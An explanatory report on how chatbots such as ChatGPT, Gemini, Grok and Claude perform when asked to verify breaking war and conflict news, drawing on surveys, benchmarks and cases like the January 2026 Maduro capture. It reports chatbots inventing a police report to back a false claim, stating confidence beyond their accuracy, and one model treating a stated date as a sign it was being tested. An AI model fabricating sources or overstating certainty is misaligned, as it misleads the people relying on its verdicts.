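# Risks of using language models to verify fast-moving news and conflict reporting

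## What does it mean to verify news as it breaks, and where are language models used for it?

Verification means using evidence to establish whether a report, image or video shows what people say it shows. A verifier might match a photograph of a burning building to satellite pictures of the street, call a witness, or find the same photograph in a post from three years earlier. Newsrooms, human rights groups and intelligence services employ specialists to do this. Members of the public, social media companies and analysts now also ask language models such questions, using the technology behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They often do so in the first hours or days of an event, when little evidence exists.

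War news is some of the hardest to verify. During the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran, fake drone footage, fabricated satellite images and edited clips often reached millions of viewers, according to *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), an article from Oxford's Reuters Institute based on interviews with investigators and journalists. Misinformation early in the war between Israel and Hamas relied more on genuine footage that people had recycled or captioned wrongly, so verifiers have to be ready for both.

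### Three questions inside "is this real?"

Someone who posts a picture of a ruined school and asks whether it is real may want to know whether a strike on a school happened, whether this picture shows it, or who fired. Evidence that answers one of these questions often does not answer the others.

To establish that the event happened, a verifier looks for independent witnesses, hospital records, satellite pictures and reports from people on the ground. The verifier checks the picture separately, using geolocation to find where it was taken by matching its features to maps, satellite pictures or other images. Shadows, weather and the earliest known upload help to date it. Investigators who preserve evidence for possible court cases must now also show whether software generated or altered the image, according to the Reuters Institute article. A provenance record, which shows who made an image,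 when, and how it has changed since, would answer much of this at once, but most phones do not attach one when they take a picture. Establishing who was responsible usually takes longest. It can depend on weapon fragments, flight paths or an official admission, and a photograph of rubble may contain none of these.

The strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab shows what happens when people confuse whether an image is real with whether the event happened. The Reuters Institute article describes a US attack that killed more than a hundred girls. AI-generated images then circulated alongside authentic photographs of the victims and their graves, so some of the pictures were fake even though the strike had happened. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, an organisation that works on video evidence of human rights abuses, saw opposition media and diaspora accounts dismiss verified photographs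 as AI-made because the lighting looked too good. In another case, the *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted a satellite image of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The image turned out to be AI-generated, but that cannot by itself establish whether a drone hit a radar.

### What a language model brings to the task

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text, and often images, that produces answers by predicting likely continuations. A chatbot is a product built on a language model, usually with web search and the company's own rules added. Two chatbots that run on similar models can therefore give different verdicts if only one searches the web, or if they search different parts of it.

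Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it has no training data. A model with a January cutoff has learned nothing about a bombing in March. To answer a question about the bombing, a chatbot depends on retrieval, in which it finds documents, usually by web search, for the model to use in its answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots with questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. All six had cutoffs before the test began, so they could not fully answer questions about new facts from training alone.

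A chatbot also uses the wording of a question as evidence, and that wording sometimes contains a false premise, or untrue assumption. "Who ordered last night's strike on the hospital?" contains one if the strike hit a warehouse. People misremember details or mix up two stories, and a chatbot that accepts the premise may name a commander for an attack that never took place.

### Why a new event is harder than an old rumour

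A picture of a shark swimming along a flooded motorway circulates after many hurricanes. Fact-checkers have examined it repeatedly, and their conclusion will be the same next year. A chatbot only needs to search for their articles and repeat that conclusion.

No such archive exists for a novel event, meaning one that happened after the model's training data ends and on which there are still few reliable reports. Suzgun and colleagues describe reporting on emerging events as incomplete at first and then changing as new facts surface. A chatbot has to search the live web, weigh sources of uncertain quality, reconcile accounts that may conflict, and get the exact details right. For example, two news agencies may honestly report different death tolls because one telephoned the hospital an hour later.

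The correct answer can also change as events develop. One of the Arabic questions in the test asked for a named spokesman's cumulative count of Islamic State-linked detainees whom officials had transferred from Syria to Iraq. An answer to such a question can match the evidence at noon and be wrong by evening without any mistake in reasoning, so a verdict on breaking news needs a time attached to it.

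A lack of coverage is also harder to interpret when an event is recent. If no newspaper mentions an earthquake said to have destroyed a capital city ten years ago, that is strong evidence that the claim is false. If the earthquake is said to have happened forty minutes ago, the lack of coverage is weak evidence, because reporters may not have arrived, the network may be down, or the search engine may not have indexed the first reports. A model that treats both cases alike will reject true news, as some chatbots did when they denied the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

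Human verifiers face the same shortage. During the Iran conflict, commercial satellite companies restricted their imagery of the Middle East, and Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the *Guardian*, told the Reuters Institute that this significantly delayed verification. Specialists can wait, or publish what they know alongside what they do not, but chatbot users generally want an immediate answer.

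### The public, the platforms and the analysts

The most visible use is in replies on X, where users have been able to tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask it questions since March 2025. In June 2025, days after Israel launched airstrikes on Iran, an AI-generated video that appeared to show drone footage of a bombed airport drew almost seven million views. Hundreds of users asked Grok whether it was real. Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reports that Grok's answers varied, sometimes from one minute to the next. Grok replied to one user that the video "likely shows real damage" and to another that it was "likely not authentic". Researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, tabulated more than 300 of Grok's responses to that post. Their wider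 analysis covered over 100,000 posts in which people asked Grok about the war during its first three days.

In the second setting, a platform can run a language model over new posts to match them against claims that fact-checkers have already rated, choose posts to label or remove, or draft a line of context. No user has to ask a question, and a single verdict can affect everyone who sees the post. On X, much of the context on posts comes from Community Notes, which users write and rate. According to Michigan Public, the Digital Forensic Research Lab found that Grok drew on Community Notes when users asked for a fact-check, and that its answers became more consistent when it did, although it still contradicted itself.

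Intelligence and humanitarian staff have a different problem, which is that they may receive far more messages, posts and field reports in a day than anyone can read. They have to triage these, sorting them by importance and credibility to decide which get attention first. A language model can translate the reports, group duplicates, summarise them and rank them. Even if the model never labels a report true or false, one it ranks near the bottom can go unread. In a fast crisis, that can amount to treating the report as false without anyone having decided to.

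### How many people do this

Good survey figures exist only for use by the public, and they mostly measure getting news from chatbots, which is broader than checking it. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10% globally, up from 7% in 2025. The figure is 17% among the youngest respondents and 5% among the oldest, and only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a separate survey across six countries, in which use of AI for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026.

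The most recent US figure is higher. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before, while 65% never did. By contrast, the Reuters Institute's global survey found that weekly use was not rising in the US or the UK, as the trade publication Press Gazette noted. The two surveys asked different questions, however, so someone who gets news from a chatbot once a month could truthfully answer "sometimes" to Pew and not count as a weekly user.

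Figures on checking are scarcer and vary more with the wording:

- In 2025, 9% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's global survey said they would turn to a chatbot to check information they suspected was false, Press Gazette reported. Social media drew 14%, and a news source they trusted 38%.
- In 2026, about a third (33%) of those who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess the reliability of a news source, according to the Reuters Institute. If that share holds across all weekly users, it comes to roughly 3% of everyone surveyed.
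- In March 2026, 24% of 1,000 US adults gave fact-checking something they had seen or heard as a reason for using chatbots to inform themselves about politics, in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). Some 56% never used chatbots for political information.

All of these rely on self-reports. The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* warns that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check anything. The same chapter finds that people aged 18 to 34 are much more likely than older people to name chatbots as a place to check. In the 2026 survey, asking a chatbot to evaluate sources ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there may be turning to chatbots partly because they lack other ways to judge what is reliable.

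Deliberate use of chatbots for breaking news looks small. St. Aubin (2026), in *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*, found that 1% of US adults went first to a chatbot, 36% to their preferred news organisation and 28% to a search engine. Among adults under 30, a search engine was the most common first choice, at 41%. People also encounter language models through search engines, since many now place a model-written summary among the results. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes. The Reuters Institute found that Google disables its AI Overviews for certain news queries, particularly on breaking or developing stories, and shows links to original reporting instead, so the 77% figure does not measure exposure in the first hours of a war.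 The summaries do appear for background searches on the same conflict.

In the nine countries that Simon and his colleagues surveyed, 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Yet only 21% of respondents gave reliability as a reason for using AI, while 64% cited getting an answer faster and more easily. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew they at least sometimes run into inaccurate information there.

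### Two ways to be wrong, and a way to decline

False acceptance means treating a false report as true or a fake image as authentic. False rejection means treating a true report as false or an authentic image as fake. Abstention means declining to give a verdict because the evidence is insufficient.

Suppose a shell hits a bakery in the invented town of Velm at dusk on 4 May. A resident posts a photograph of the damage, and a reader asks a chatbot whether it is real. The chatbot's search finds an article with a similar picture of a bakery fire in another town in 2023, and the chatbot replies that the resident's photograph is old, which is a false rejection. An hour later, somebody else posts the 2023 picture with the caption "Velm tonight". This time the search finds the first genuine reports of the shelling, and the chatbot replies that the picture shows it, which is a false acceptance.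 In both cases, the chatbot's only mistake is about when and where the photograph was taken. A tool that only detects AI-generated images would miss both mistakes, because both photographs are authentic.

The Michigan Public story includes examples of each outcome. The replies that took the generated airport video for real damage were false acceptances. A false rejection occurred after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, shared a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. ChatGPT labeled the photograph fake when some people submitted it, and accusations against Newsom spread before a team under Hany Farid, a media forensics specialist at Berkeley, authenticated it. When NPR reporters tried several chatbots on images supposedly from the Israel–Iran war, Claude abstained, responding that it could not authenticate the content one way or the other. ChatGPT and Gemini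 correctly answered that one image did not come from that war, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. A tally of verdicts would count those answers as correct, although anyone who repeated the attributions would have spread a new error.

Abstention avoids both errors, but it is correct only while the evidence is insufficient. In Velm, "I cannot tell" would be a sound answer at nine in the evening. By the next morning, when a reporter is at the bakery and a search would find the 2023 article, the same answer would leave the reader unsure of something others had already established.

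## How does a language model judge an event it was never trained on?

A chatbot answers a question about breaking news in roughly six steps. It interprets the question, decides whether to search the web, writes search queries, selects sources from the results, reconciles those sources with what it learned in training, and writes an answer. Users often see only the last step, so an answer based on this morning's reports can read much like one based on training data from two years ago.

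### What a model can judge without searching

Without a search, a model can judge a new event only from general knowledge about the people, places and kinds of claim involved, which is sometimes enough. Even with no news from this year's World Economic Forum, a model can reject a claim that the forum implants microchips in people. But it cannot establish from general knowledge whether a shell hit the bakery in Velm on 4 May.

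*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) checks how often a model has a basis for judging claims about events it doesn't know. The researchers asked a model about 20 events and kept the eight of which it had no reliable knowledge. They then gave it 800 AI-generated false claims about those eight events and asked for a verdict on each and the basis for it. Among the 240 claims they drew at random for their main experiment, the model gave general knowledge as its basis for 122, no reliable basis for 108, resemblance to a known conspiracy theory for nine, and recall of a specific fact for one. These labels come from the model itself and may not describe how it reached its verdicts. Because all the claims were false, a tendency to reject anything odd would have looked like good judgement.

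*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less accurate models are on claims that postdate their training by comparing claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025. The score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, fell from 70.07% to 48.74%. The score is a macro F1, which averages performance on true and false claims so that a model cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. The correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the truth fell from 0.405 to −0.022, where random guessing would give zero. GPT-4o answered "unknown" for 29% of the later claims, up from 7.5% of the earlier ones, but this was still far too rare given that it could barely tell which of the later claims were true. The score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, fell less, from 72.91% to 64.36%, perhaps because its training data covered more of the recent events.

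These figures are for older models working without search. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o web access, its score across the whole test rose from 64.50% to 83.83%. To save money, they retested only the claims it had got wrong the first time. The new score therefore doesn't account for any right answers that search would have made wrong, so the true gain was probably smaller.

### Reading the question

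If a user asks a model "Why did they shell the bakery?", the model might explain an attack that never happened or deny a real one.

*CANDY* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), a test of fact-checking on about 20,000 Chinese-language claims, found that models accepted false claims in many of their answers. One claim held that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. Police found that no such case had occurred, but a model replied that the story was not a rumour and cited a made-up police report and a made-up confirmation from the local government. When the researchers took claims that had caused errors and rephrased them as questions, fabrication in GPT-4o's answers fell to 14%, and the responses reasoned better or acknowledged gaps in knowledge. The smallest models labelled most claims false, including true ones. A model that lacks knowledge of an event can therefore either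 accept or reject a claim about it, depending on the model and the wording.

A model also needs the right date to interpret "last night" or "the current president", and training does not reliably supply one, because the data span many years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests which year models assume by having them complete sentences about recurring events, for example by naming the host city of the most recent Winter Olympics. If a model names PyeongChang, its implied year is between 2018 and 2021. The paper also examines verb tense. The past tense dominated throughout, even for events near a model's cutoff, where the model might have been expected to shift towards the present and future. Companies can put today's date in the instructions that accompany each question, but this helps only if the model treats that date as real.

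### Deciding whether to search

Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots do not do it for every question. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users' conversations to four models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat used search on 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The researchers then reran the prompts on which each model had searched, with search switched off, and had another language model rate the factuality of both sets of answers on a scale up to 5.

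| Model | Prompts searched, of 1,000 | Factuality with search | Same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Search helped three of the models and slightly hurt Claude, which searched most often. Each model searched on a different set of prompts, so the scores can't be used to rank the models. Most of the prompts were also ordinary requests, and searching unnecessarily for a recipe does less harm than failing to search when asked about a war.

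Part of the difference between models comes from the instructions that companies write. Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions that circulate online as GPT-5.3-chat's. The model then ran searches for 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

Models search more reliably when a question clearly concerns the present. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) put 288 questions to four OpenAI and Anthropic models. The answers, such as who currently runs a company, had changed after the models' cutoffs. The models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions and got none of the others right, as expected when the training data contain only the old answer.

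A gap in a model's training data may be harder to detect when the question involves a familiar name. A question about an unknown official exposes the gap, but the data contain years of text about Nicolás Maduro as Venezuela's president, so a model can have plenty of material for an answer about him and still lack the fact the answer depends on.

### The morning of 3 January 2026

The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported that US forces captured Maduro early that Saturday and flew him to New York the same day. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Wired used the free default versions of the three chatbots, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed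 the user's confusion partly on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also rejected the premise and said Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

The wording of the question and ChatGPT's training data could explain its answer. The question assumed that the United States had invaded and asked only why. It named Maduro, who featured heavily in the training data, which ended in September 2024 for this version of ChatGPT. In those data, he was in office, and the United States had imposed sanctions on his government and charged him with crimes but had not invaded. If ChatGPT did not search the web, the most likely continuation was to correct the user. An explanation of the user's mistake would naturally follow, and ChatGPT did suggest that people were confusing the sanctions and charges with military action.

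Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT Wired's question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the product was inconsistent about when it searched. They called the failure a product defect because OpenAI advertises web search as the feature that keeps answers current.

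The Tow Center's explanation is the more convincing of the two, because Claude and Gemini also had cutoffs and still handled the question on the same morning. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT's wrong answer described the world of 2024, but a search should have kept that answer from reaching the user. Still, the retest does not prove that ChatGPT failed to search on 3 January. Much more coverage existed two days later, and OpenAI may have changed something by then. Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT had the story right within a couple of hours. He took this for a patch, but users would have seen the same change if ChatGPT had made a different decision about whether to search.

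In a third account, Perplexity spokesman Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore used less computing power on the question and may have answered from stale data. It is unclear from Dwyer's explanation what triggered the flag. If it was the improbable premise, the system would be least likely to run a fresh search on questions about improbable events, which need one most.

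### From query to sources

When a chatbot searches, it has to condense the user's question into a short query. Nearly 80% of the user prompts that Amani and colleagues examined had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Many of the terms in a first query came from earlier in the conversation, so a user who has spent ten minutes discussing a false story may have shaped the search before asking whether the story is true. Later queries take terms from earlier results and become more specific about dates, places and names. This helps if the first results were relevant, but can take the search further off topic if they were not. In the Velm case, a query about a bakery fire would find the 2023 article about another town, while one about shelling in Velm on 4 May might find the first reports from residents.

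The search engines behind the chatbots also return different pages. On average, ChatGPT received about 14 results per query and DeepSeek about five. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's. During the first hour of an attack, those sites may hold the only witness footage as well as most of the hoaxes, so a chatbot that leaves them out may avoid the hoaxes but miss the footage.

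Shared names can also mislead a model. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) asked models to forecast whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. One model answered correctly without any news, but incorrectly after receiving search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and more coverage. A model checking war reports could similarly confuse towns that share a name.

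Kale had annotators sort the errors that models made after searching. They attributed 43.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors to a badly written query, 40.1% to outdated or weak sources, and 16.2% to a failure to use good evidence that the search had found. Kale also tested the models with a separate program doing the search. It sent each question to Google, and the model received a summary of the top two results. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 88.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 71.4% to 90.9% for GPT-5. The models could mostly use the right page when they got it, which fits Suzgun and colleagues' finding that retrieval problems caused over 70% of errors on same-day news.

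But Kale's questions had settled, well-documented answers. Early reports of a strike may conflict or all come from one person, so the last two steps probably matter more for breaking news than Kale's percentages suggest.

### Why a true surprise resembles a hoax

Before reading any reports, a model already has some tendency to treat a claim as likely or unlikely, based on patterns in its training data. A careful reader has one too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives the correct way to combine this starting point with what the reports say:

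odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Language models do not normally work through this formula, but it shows what they have to balance.

Suppose the odds that the US captured a foreign president last night are 1 to 10,000 before anyone looks at the news, and that a report from a major news agency is 1,000 times more likely to appear if the capture happened than if it did not. (Both numbers are invented.) One report raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If a second agency independently confirms the story, the odds rise to 100 to 1, or about 99%. A model that never searches will stay at 1 to 10,000, and one that stops at the first report or underestimates how reliable the agencies are will also reject the story even if it is true.

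A hoax about a president's capture and the first true report of one both make a shocking claim about a famous person, with no earlier coverage to support it. Fake images can make the true report look even more like a hoax. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) documented that AI-generated photographs of Maduro in custody spread on 3 January before the US government had released any official ones. The fact-check was correct about the photographs and also stated that the White House had confirmed the capture, but a model that read only the headline could easily count it as evidence that the capture had not happened.

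Some recent models have disputed even the current date. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025. The model's training data ran only through 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery before eventually accepting the date.

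Web access did not entirely remove the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a post by a regular user of several models, quotes the reasoning text that Gemini 3 Pro generated before its answers in February 2026. When asked who led the Department of War, the model found current news stories but described them in its reasoning as "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it treated the stated date of 12 February 2026 as a sign that it was being tested. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so these examples show a model discounting good evidence but still reaching a correct verdict. Because one user selected the examples, they do not show how often this happens.

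### When the first results are rumours

A model could avoid denying surprising but true events by giving fresh search results more weight than what it learned in training. That would have helped on 3 January, but it creates a risk that the model will accept false reports when the first results are wrong.

In another example with invented numbers, someone posts that a shell has also hit the hospital in Velm. Because the town is under fire, the odds that the claim is true might be 1 to 4, or 20%, before any evidence. If an anonymous post of this kind is twice as likely to appear when the claim is true, the odds become 1 to 2, or about 33%. Nine other accounts then copy the post. The copies add no evidence because they all depend on the same person, so the probability should stay at 33%. A model that counted all ten posts as independent witnesses would double the odds ten times and reach 256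 to 1, or more than 99%.

Karkar and Chopra found that news sometimes led models into errors of this sort. They gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and then repeated the questions with up to ten news snippets each. One question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no. When given headlines that described such a rise as likely, it switched to yes. The effect of news varied by category. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, rose from 40% to 68% on finance but fell from 88% to 76% on geopolitics. Each category had only 25 questions, so the drop in geopolitics is a difference of three correct answers. Forecasting differs from verification, but both require a model to distinguish a report that something has happened from speculation that it might.

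Search can also make a model too ready to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. In long conversations, one unnecessary search tended to lead to more. Models were much better at abstaining when the results contained direct negative evidence. In breaking news, that might be a line saying that officials have not established who fired. A chatbot can easily miss such a line when it reads ten short excerpts instead of one full report.

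### Wording the verdict

A user can judge an answer about a new event only if the answer makes clear how recent its information is. Guo and colleagues found that models acknowledged their cutoffs less than 30% of the time on average when given claims from before those cutoffs, though one model, Yi-large, did so in over 95% of cases. These were older models, with cutoffs no later than August 2024. Leaving out the cutoff matters even for older claims, because a fact such as who is president can go out of date after training ends.

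A date does not help much if the rest of the answer contradicts it. Perplexity's answer about Maduro included the words "as of late 2025", but it also contained an unqualified statement that no US invasion had captured him and a warning that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. The Tow Center researchers were too generous in calling the answer technically accurate because of the date. "My information ends in late 2025, and I have not checked today's news" would have been accurate and much more useful.

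Searching the web can make a model's wording more confident than the evidence warrants. Kale asked models to state their confidence on 783 older factual questions, with and without web search. With search, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 86.8%, but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. The other three models also became overconfident.

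An answer that links to sources can still mix what a search found with what training made likely. Amani and colleagues split chatbot answers into individual claims and compared each one with the pages the chatbot had retrieved. At least 15% to 20% of the claims matched none of those pages, and these scored lowest for factuality. An answer about Velm could link to a genuine report of the shelling but name the side that fired based only on which army had usually shelled the town before.

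## How accurate are chatbots on news that is hours old?

In February 2026, the best chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about that day's news. They did worse on open-ended questions, on stories in Hindi, and especially on questions that contained a mistake. In other tests, which asked about false stories or graded whole answers, chatbots failed between 7% and 45% of the time. The rates vary largely because the testers counted different things as failures.

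### Same-day stories from the BBC

A Stanford-led team, Suzgun and colleagues, made the most controlled measurement. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 stories from each of the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to turn the stories into 25 questions per service per day, or 2,100 in all. Each question was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and had five options. The wrong options were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off. Six models answered the questions the same day, using their own companies' web search.

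| Model | All six languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

At these rates, Gemini 3 Flash makes a mistake about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in seven. GPT-4o mini is an older, smaller model that the researchers included for reference. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

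On 6 April, the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without the five answer options, because people who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply any. Without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The drop was 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 lost about 15 points overall but 32 in Arabic. The lower figures are a better guide to ordinary use, but the graders marked "I could not find this" as wrong, so some of the drop comes from abstentions, which don't mislead users.

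The researchers also repeated the English questions with web search switched off. Accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. Even those scores overstate what the models knew, because a blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time. A model that knew 46% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%:

0.46 + 0.54 × 0.20 ≈ 0.57

A model can also rule out unlikely options using background information about a story, so the share of questions it could answer without guessing was probably even lower.

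### What the wrong answers had in common

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types, and at least two of the three agreed on 90.6% of them.

| Type of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The search found a related source with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information but gave its answer in an unusable form |
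| Inference override | 8.2% | The model replaced what a source reported with its own reasoning |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model confused dates or used old information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model dropped a word such as "proposed" |

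Several of the published examples concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The BBC reported that nine people had died, six of them children. GPT-5 answered that five were children and linked to *People* magazine. Another question was when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe. The BBC gave the time as after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro answered 15:30, which it got by adding the "more than two hours" that students had spent inside to the time the school's lockdown began. The answer cited four sources and would not look odd to a reader.

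Some of the errors are debatable. The BBC wrote that the television drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from figures for each season, answered five million, and was marked wrong. The test measures whether a chatbot can recover what the BBC reported, which is usually but not always true.

The models rarely had trouble finding a single detail in the right source, but a longer answer gives a model more chances to make mistakes. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) tested web browsers with built-in models that summarise the article on the screen, so the models didn't have to search for a source. The article fully supported 82.8% of summary sentences overall and 81.1% for stories about world affairs. The rest contradicted the article or made claims that couldn't be confirmed from it.

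### Hindi and other languages

All six models did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India, they answered 10–12%, as English maritime sources do, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7%.

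Two features of the test may exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, which were harder for the models in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from US servers, which may have steered the search engines towards English pages. Still, Hindi trailed even when the researchers compared only education stories across languages.

French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within 2.4 points of English, so the problem does not affect all non-English languages equally. The Hindi failures often involved small places, with questions about a village incident, a local administrative detail, or a statement by someone the English-language press had not covered. The first reports of violence in a remote district are much like these, so a chatbot could do well on an attack on a capital city and badly on an attack on a village in the same war.

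The language of a question can also affect how favourably a chatbot describes a government. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Someone who asks in a government's own language whether its army shelled a town may therefore get an answer closer to the official account. But chatbots can also find evidence in languages the user doesn't read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised a Turkish source for him, the only one that had debunked a conspiracy theory.

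### Questions with a mistake in them

Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in questions about real stories, as a user might after misremembering a headline. In one question, they wrote that all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe had been found dead, then asked who made up the group of six survivors. One answer option repeated the BBC's description of the nine victims word for word. The model could also choose a sixth option, that it had insufficient information.

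Four models each answered 100 of these questions, all in English. On ordinary questions over the same four days, they scored between 88% and 96%.

| Model | Correct answers | False premises flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than blind guessing, which would score about 17%, and it accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

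The first column makes Claude look worse than it would to a user. Claude often pointed out the mistake in the question and then chose a wrong option, which scored zero. In an ordinary conversation, the user would have seen the warning. Grok 4 had the opposite problem, since it often reached the right answer without mentioning that anything was wrong with the question. It is also not quite clear what the researchers counted as correct, because they describe it in one place as rejecting the premise or recovering the real facts, and in another as abstaining. The second column is more useful for someone checking a rumour, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude are ahead in it.

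These questions were designed to mislead, so the scores don't measure how often chatbots fail when real users make mistakes. They still show that a high score on well-formed questions is a poor guide to how a chatbot will answer when a user has a detail wrong.

### Why chatbots did better against propaganda

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, got much better results from a similar question. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. The testers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six rejected the premise.

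The full test used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the testers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July, they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed completely, compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%).

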